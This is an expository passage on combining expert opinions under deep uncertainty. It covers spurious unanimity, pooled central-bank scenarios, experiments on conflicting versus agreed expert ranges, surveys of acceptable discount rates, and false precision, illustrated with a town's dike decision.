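Several economists have tried to keep a narrower version of the principle. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, argue that tastes cannot be wrong but beliefs can. They count unanimous support only if everyone would still prefer the option under some single shared belief. The councillors' dike fails this test, because the first councillor needs *p* to be above 0.55 and the second needs it below 0.45. A stricter test would require everyone to prefer the option under each person's belief. Gilboa and Samuelson, in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, later suggested that the single-belief test may be too narrow for people without one precise probability distribution, which describes many people facing deep uncertainty.

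Another reply is to respect unanimity only where people want the same outcomes. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) develops such conditions, including one that requires the group to keep every combination of its members' beliefs under consideration. Belief dominance avoids the councillors' problem similarly, by scoring every option on one shared measure, such as total loss. Even if A and C favour the smaller dike for quite different reasons, its expected loss will be lower if either of them is right.

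A shared goal does not completely remove the problem. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) describes a case that Mongin and Pivato call "complementary ignorance", in which people hold different evidence. For example, in a race between three equally matched horses, one person has learned that horse 1 cannot win and another that horse 2 cannot, so each gives horse 3 a 50% chance. If a bet on horse 3 pays £100 and a bet on either horse 1 or horse 2 winning pays £110, both people prefer the £110 bet, and it belief-dominates the other. Yet if they had talked, they would have known that horse 3 was certain to win. This is another reason for experts to share their evidence before an analyst compares their beliefs.

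Disagreement can also be a reason to distrust all the experts. Suppose an investment gains 1 in two situations and loses 2 in a third. Some experts are certain of the first situation and others are certain of the second, so they all recommend investing. They cannot all be right, and a decision maker may doubt that any of them understands the problem. If the decision maker therefore raises the probability of the third situation above one in three, it is better not to invest. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) discusses a similar example and concludes that unanimity is a more reasonable guide when the decision maker has confidence in the experts.

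Mongin did not think spurious unanimity undermines democratic decisions. A council that votes unanimously for a dike has the authority to build it, whatever its members' reasons. But the vote is weak evidence that the dike is a good idea, so the council should record why each member supports it and check whether the reasons can all be true.

### Combining a committee's scenarios

*Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy* proposes a way for central bankers to make their reasons explicit. A member who wants lower interest rates may expect a recession, or may simply mind unemployment more than inflation, and a single forecast does not show which. Under the proposal, each member would work with staff on a scenario that reflects the member's own assumptions and preferred model of the economy. The staff would express each scenario as a probability distribution and combine them:

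*f*(*y*) = *α*₀*p*₀(*y*) + *α*₁*p*₁(*y*) + … + *α*ⱼ*p*ⱼ(*y*)

Here *y* is an outcome such as economic growth, *p*₀ is the staff's main forecast, and the other *p*s are the scenarios. This is a linear pool in which a computer chooses the weights *α* that bring the combined distribution closest to a reference distribution, such as a statistical forecast or a survey of economists. The weights do not come from the members' past accuracy.

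The researchers tested the method on scenarios Federal Reserve staff had written, not on members' own views. In December 2007, shortly before the worst of the financial crisis, these scenarios included a credit crunch. One possible reference, from the New York Fed, gave a 25% chance that the economy would shrink over the following year. With that reference, the credit crunch received a weight of 24%. The other reference, from a survey of professional forecasters, gave a 7% chance, and the credit crunch received a weight of 1%.

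So committee members who agreed on every scenario could still disagree about which reference to use, and that choice could leave almost no weight on the scenario closest to what happened. Even in the calmer conditions of December 2018, a recession caused by financial markets received a weight of 7% with one reference and 0.3% with another. The researchers recommend reporting the weights for each reference, but warn that the weights are generally not probabilities and that the method assesses risks without recommending a policy. A committee that wanted a decision could test each interest-rate path under every member's scenario and drop the dominated paths, if its members agreed on how to trade off inflation against unemployment.

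### Scientists who agreed on results but not on methods

Some evidence suggests that specialists can agree on a conclusion while disagreeing about the uncertainty behind it. In *Equipped to deal with uncertainty in climate and impacts predictions* (Wesselink, Challinor and colleagues, 2014), 11 members of a British research project reviewed four of the project's papers, on heat waves, extreme rainfall, marine ecosystems and crops. They disagreed sharply about how well the papers measured uncertainty. For one paper, one reviewer thought the methods had captured most of the uncertainty from every important source, while another thought they had not done so for any. The two statisticians never said that the methods in any paper had captured most of the uncertainty from any source.

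Yet the reviewers generally had high confidence in the papers' statements about consequences for society. The papers' own authors had high confidence in the result in six of eight self-assessments, but in four of those six they had low confidence in how they had assessed its uncertainty.

Wesselink and colleagues suggest that experts use their training to judge whether a result is right even when they cannot prove it. The wording of a result may also matter, because people can accept the direction of an effect without accepting anyone's bounds on its size. Wesselink and colleagues recommend statements about processes, such as that higher temperatures make crops mature sooner and so reduce yields, over bare ranges such as a fall of 10% to 70%. But the reviewers were few, they were colleagues, and some were judging their own work, so their confidence may reflect loyalty or shared habits as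 much as sound results. They also did not have to choose between options, which is harder than endorsing a statement because a choice such as the height of a dike can depend on the size of the effect as well as its direction.

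## Whether expert consensus makes people accept a decision

A dike can meet the council's standard in every tested case and still be unacceptable to the people who have to pay for it. The satisficing scores and regrets calculated earlier measure how a dike performs in a model, not whether residents will vote for the tax or a minister will approve the grant.

Analysts often hope that agreement among experts will help people accept a decision, and it could help in several ways. Residents might be more confident in the facts if all three dike experts accept a range of 0.4 to 1.8 metres than if each gives a different one. They might also trust the procedure more, because experts who reached a shared position have presumably listened to each other. Agreement could also protect officials. If the sea tops the dike in 2070, a council that followed an agreed range could defend its decision more easily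 than one that sided with one expert against another. That protection could make the council bolder even if residents ignore the experts.

Most available experiments test confidence in the facts and in the experts who supply them. There is much less evidence about trust in the procedure or protection for officials.

### An agreed range or two conflicting numbers

In a typical experiment, people see the same numbers in two forms. In the first, two experts agree that the probability of an event is somewhere between 25% and 75%. In the second, one expert says 25% and the other says 75%. The extremes and the midpoint are the same, so someone who cared only about the numbers might treat the two cases alike. Conflict aversion is a preference for the first case, where the experts agree on a range.

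In three studies, Smithson (1999), in *Conflict aversion*, found that people clearly preferred agreeing sources to conflicting ones when the possible outcome was good. When it was bad, they split almost evenly, and when a bad outcome was very likely, they tended to prefer the conflicting sources, perhaps because one of them offered some hope. A flood is a bad outcome, so these results give a town little reason to expect that residents will prefer an agreed range.

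The effect on credibility was more consistent. People found conflicting sources less credible than vague sources that agreed, whether the outcome was good or bad. Smithson suggests that disagreement makes people suspect the sources. It also forces them to disagree with at least one source.

Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise*, put a similar choice to 80 insurance professionals in the United States, about two-thirds of them actuaries. The insurers imagined covering 1,000 homes against flood, hurricane or fire, with a claim of $100,000 for each badly damaged home. Two modelling firms advised them on the yearly probability of damage. The firms either agreed on 1%, agreed on a range of 0.5% to 2%, or disagreed, with one confidently giving 0.5% and the other 2%.

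Each insurer saw three of the nine possible scenarios, covering each hazard once and each kind of advice once. They gave the lowest premium they would charge, excluding administrative costs. The table shows the geometric mean of the premiums for a one-year contract.

| Hazard | Firms agree on 1% | Firms agree on 0.5% to 2% | One firm says 0.5%, the other 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | $1,137 | $1,614 | $1,479 |
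| Flood | $1,342 | $1,620 | $1,758 |
| Hurricane | $1,369 | $1,549 | $1,765 |
| All three | $1,281 | $1,596 | $1,668 |

Compared with an agreed figure of 1%, the agreed range raised premiums by 25% and the conflict raised them by 30%. The 4.5% difference between the range and the conflict was not statistically significant (p = 0.45). Compared with the range, conflict raised premiums by 8.5% for floods and 13.9% for hurricanes, but neither difference was significant. For fires it lowered them by 8.3%, which was just significant (p = 0.049) and the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

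With only 80 people and widely varying premiums, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Cabantous and colleagues also cite an earlier study that found conflict aversion among French actuaries. But their results suggest that turning a disagreement into an agreed range makes insurers little more willing to take on a risk. Insurers were also no more confident in their one-year premiums with the agreed range, averaging 3.11 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3.16 with the conflict and 3.55 when both firms said 1%.

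Even the 25% increase may not mainly reflect a dislike of uncertainty. An insurer who simply averaged 0.5% and 2% would get 1.25%, which raises the expected loss by 25%, from $1,000 to $1,250. Cabantous and colleagues tried to allow for this by subtracting the expected loss from each premium, but they subtracted $1,125, apparently through an arithmetic error. Subtracting $1,250 instead leaves an average margin of about $857 for the agreed range and $823 for the conflict, compared with $632 for the agreed 1%. Some dislike of uncertainty probably remains, but less than the published figures suggest.

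Conflict did damage the advisers' reputation when the risk was fire. All 26 insurers who heard both firms agree on 1% thought both were competent, compared with 79% when the firms agreed on a range and 60% when they disagreed. Insurers have plenty of data on house fires, so they may reasonably expect competent firms to reach the same answer. For hurricanes, the shares were 66% when the firms agreed on 1%, 80% when they agreed on a range and 69% when they disagreed. About half of the insurers found it unusual that both firms gave exactly 1%. Each of these groups had fewer than 30 people, and the hurricane differences were not significant. Still, the results suggest that experts who agree too precisely on a deeply uncertain quantity could lose credibility.

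### Seeing only one kind of advice

People may be more averse to conflicting advice when they can compare it directly with advice that agrees. In the experiment in *Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information*, participants chose between a small certain payment and a larger uncertain one. They treated the uncertain payment much the same whether sources agreed on a range for its probability or conflicted. But when they had to choose between two uncertain payments that differed only in this way, they overwhelmingly chose the one with the agreed range.

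Dan, Sanghvi and Levy (2023), in *Preference Reversal in Informationally-Conflicted Decisions*, describe what seems to be an early version of the same experiment. The certain payment was $5 and the uncertain prizes went up to $120. The disagreement between sources ranged from mild (40% against 60%) to extreme (10% against 90%).

Residents deciding about a dike usually see only one report and can't compare it with a version in which the same experts agreed, so consensus may matter less to them than direct comparisons in a laboratory suggest. The laboratory lotteries also offered gains, and Smithson found that conflict aversion was strongest for gains.

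Disclosing a disagreement can also give undue influence to the experts who sound surest. Baillon and colleagues (2012) found that people give extra weight to advisers who express certainty. In the dike example, that would favour A, whose range is 0.6 metres wide, over C, whose range is three times as wide. The council could reduce this effect by publishing each expert's reasons and any test results beside the range.

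The dike experts also disagree in a way that these experiments did not test, because each gives a range and the ranges differ. Smithson (2015), in *Probability judgments under ambiguity and conflict*, reported that no studies had yet examined how people combine estimates that are both vague and conflicting. Experts' bounds for a deeply uncertain parameter are usually both.

### Rates that economists would accept

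Experts themselves may accept a number they would not have chosen. *Discounting Disentangled*, the 2018 survey on the social discount rate, asked economists for the rate they recommended and for the lowest and highest rates they "would be comfortable with recommending". The researchers invited 627 economists who had published on discounting in leading journals, and 185 gave numerical answers.

The recommended rates ran from 0% to 10%, with a median of 2%. The acceptable ranges revealed more agreement:

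| Measure | Share of experts |
|---|---|
| Recommended a rate between 1% and 3% | 68% |
| Would accept a rate of 2% | 77% |
| Would accept at least one rate between 1% and 3% | 92% |

Acceptable ranges can overlap even when recommendations differ. Suppose three economists recommend 1%, 2.5% and 4%, and would accept 0% to 2%, 1.5% to 3.5%, and 2% to 5% respectively. All three would accept 2%, although none recommends it. Such a range describes which recommendations an expert would accept, whereas a credible interval describes where the expert thinks a true value lies.

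The 92% includes every expert whose acceptable range overlaps the interval from 1% to 3%, even if the expert rejects some rates within it. An economist who accepts only 0% to 1.2% is counted, and so is one who accepts only 2.8% to 5%, yet there is no rate that both accept. Widening the interval can only increase this percentage, so the 77% for a single rate is better evidence of agreement.

Agreement on the interval would also leave many decisions open. Damage of £1 million in 100 years is worth about £370,000 today at a discount rate of 1%, £138,000 at 2% and £52,000 at 3%. A flood defence that prevented this damage for £100,000 would be worthwhile at the two lower rates but not at 3%.

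Of the rates used in public debate, Nicholas Stern's 1.4% was acceptable to 58% of the surveyed experts and William Nordhaus's 4.5% to 31%, so a government looking for wide support would do better with 2% than with either. The sample may lean slightly low, because Europeans were more likely to reply and recommended lower rates on average (1.9%, compared with 2.6% for everyone else). In a follow-up of economists who had not replied, the average was 2.0%, but only 13 gave a rate.

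The economists did not agree on how to reach 2%. A standard formula, the simple Ramsey rule, calculates the rate as

pure time preference + (elasticity of marginal utility × growth in consumption per person)

The elasticity measures how quickly extra money loses value as people become richer. When the researchers applied the formula to each expert's answers, the median result was 3%, and only 36 experts had recommended the rate the formula gave. Some had lowered their rate because future growth is uncertain or nature will become scarcer. Others had raised it because public money could earn more elsewhere. If new evidence weakened one of these reasons, some experts might leave the consensus while others stayed.

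### From discount rates to climate targets

Hänsel, Drupp and colleagues (2020), in *Climate economics support for the UN climate targets*, calculated the best climate policy under each of 173 experts' recommended values for pure time preference and elasticity. They did not use the experts' acceptable ranges. They made the calculations with DICE, Nordhaus's model, which balances the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming.

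In 76% of the runs, the best policy kept warming below 2°C in 2100, and in 32% it kept warming below 1.5°C. In Nordhaus's original analysis, the best policy led to 3.5°C. Much of the difference came from other updates to the model, including newer climate science and higher damage estimates. With Nordhaus's own discounting parameters, the updated model gave 2.0°C. The results also depend on the assumption that the world can remove large amounts of carbon dioxide from the air after 2050.

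The results also depended on how the researchers summarised the experts' views. They first took the median of each parameter separately and ran the model once, which gave a carbon price of $208 per ton in 2020 and warming of 1.4°C by 2100. They then ran the model with each expert's answers and took the median of the results at each date, which gave $101 and 1.8°C. Either result could be described as the typical expert's view, but the first method gave a carbon price about twice as high from the same answers. The central 95% of the experts' prices ranged from $17 to $520.

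A policy that is best in DICE may still be politically impossible. Hänsel and colleagues point to the reactions against carbon taxes in Canada and France in 2018 and 2019, and list lobbying by powerful industries, fear of losing business to other countries, the belief that carbon taxes hurt the poor, and many people's resistance to higher prices. Agreement among economists on a discount rate would not remove any of these obstacles, because none is mainly a dispute about discounting.

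A later survey also found strong support for the 2% rate among philosophers with expertise in discounting (Nesje, Drupp and colleagues, 2023, *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*). It had 29 participants, according to University of Copenhagen's *Philosophers agree with economists on climate action*. The philosophers and economists differ on how ethics should enter the analysis. In University of Exeter's *Philosophy aligns with economics on how to value future generations in climate policy*, Ben Groom, who worked on the surveys of both groups, predicts that the paper will help build consensus for new guidance in the US government. This is plausible, since officials who want to change a rate could cite support from two disciplines, but neither survey measured whether such support changes what officials do.

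### Few tests with real decisions

The insurers priced imaginary policies, and the lottery players had no reason to care about the events behind the probabilities. Neither group had to live with the results of a decision, such as a tax, a construction site or a flood. The water agency in Southern California did face a real decision, but it reportedly won support without asking its customers to agree on a forecast, so its experience provides little evidence about the effect of expert consensus.

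Real decisions also have winners and losers. A resident whose view the dike would block may accept the experts' range and still vote against the dike. Another may vote for it without reading the report, because it would raise the value of their house. So even if consensus makes the experts more credible, it could have little effect on votes.

A town could test this before a real consultation. It could send every household the same three ranges and proposal, and tell a random half that the experts had also agreed on a joint range. It could then compare support for the dike, trust in the council and turnout between the two halves. The town would have to send everyone the full information before the final vote, so the experiment would measure first reactions and not the result of the vote.

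### Agreement mistaken for certainty

Agreement can also make a problem seem easier than it is. When both modelling firms gave the insurers a flood probability of exactly 1%, only 2 of 25 insurers thought it highly difficult to estimate. When the firms agreed on a range, 22 of 26 did, and when the firms conflicted, all 29 did. The insurers seem to have taken exact agreement as a sign that the problem was easy. US insurers had little experience with floods, because a federal programme provides most of the cover, so they may have relied more on such signs. For hurricanes, more than 80% thought the task highly difficult whatever advice they received.

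An expert panel that wants its advice accepted may therefore be tempted to agree on something more precise than its evidence supports. To prevent this, Kandlikar, Risbey and Dessai (2005), in *Representing and communicating deep uncertainty in climate-change assessments*, propose that experts start with the most precise kind of answer and move to less precise kinds until they reach one they can defend. The table lists the six levels of precision, with invented examples for the dike.

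| Level | What the expert reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full distribution | A probability for every range of values, with reasons for the shape | Sea-level rise by 2040 |
| Bounds | The 5th and 95th percentiles | A rise of 0.4 to 1.8 metres by 2100 |
| Order of magnitude | A rough size | About a metre, not ten centimetres or ten metres |
| Expected direction | An increase or a decrease, with reasons | The sea will keep rising after 2100 |
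| Ambiguous direction | Good arguments both ways | Storms may become more or less frequent |
| Effective ignorance | Only weak arguments | What the town will use its harbour for in 2150 |

To report bounds, the expert must describe anything that could make them much wider, and revise them if necessary. The true value should fall outside the bounds roughly one time in ten. This would stop an expert who knows only the order of magnitude from giving a 90% range just to complete the form.

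Kandlikar and colleagues applied the levels to a 2001 IPCC chart of the influences on the Earth's energy balance. The chart showed a range for every influence, although the IPCC rated scientific understanding as "very low" for most of them and warned that the ranges had no statistical basis. The researchers thought the evidence supported a full distribution for greenhouse gases, but probably only an ambiguous direction for mineral dust, which might warm or cool the planet.

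They also argue, citing Smithson, that people are more likely to trust an account that comes from a consensus, even if it is less precise. Smithson's results support this claim about credibility, but they are weaker evidence about people's preferences on climate change, where the outcomes are mostly bad.

The procedure has a practical drawback, because nobody can enter "expected direction" into a decision model. An analyst who gets that answer still has to choose a range to test, and should label it as their own choice. Kandlikar and colleagues accept that their scheme is less uniform than one that puts a number on everything, but they prefer this to "illusory precision".

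Readers can also miss the uncertainty in a careful report. In a 24-country study that Smithson reanalysed, people read ICPP phrases such as "very likely" as probabilities closer to 50% than the scientists had meant. Printing the numerical range beside the phrase only partly corrected this. Participants also gave lowest, highest and best estimates of the intended probability, and about three-quarters of the best estimates were within 5 percentage points of the midpoint between the other two. If people treat an agreed range for sea level the same way, many will remember the midpoint, 1.1 metres, and forget that the panel gave a range of 0.4 to 1.8 metres.

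Parker and Risbey, in *False Precision, Surprise and Improved Uncertainty Assessment*, set two requirements for a report on uncertainty. It should match what the expert believes, and it should cover every important source of uncertainty, including the risk of surprises. Some climate projection methods fail the second requirement because they give zero probability to any change that no model predicted. For groups, the first requirement is hard even to define, because members may still disagree after an open discussion. Parker and Risbey do not settle whether "the group's" uncertainty exists in that case.

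They show how false precision can change a decision. In their example, an official will adopt a policy only if an event's probability is above 65%. The experts' evidence supports only a range of 60% to 80%, but they report 70%, so the official adopts the policy. If they had reported the range, the official might have waited.

The dike council could make the same mistake. If it requires a 75% chance that the sea will stay within the smaller dike's limit, and sees only the equal-weight pool's figure of 75%, it will approve the smaller dike. A council that also saw C's figure of 43% might still approve it, but would know that the dike falls far short of the council's standard if C is right.
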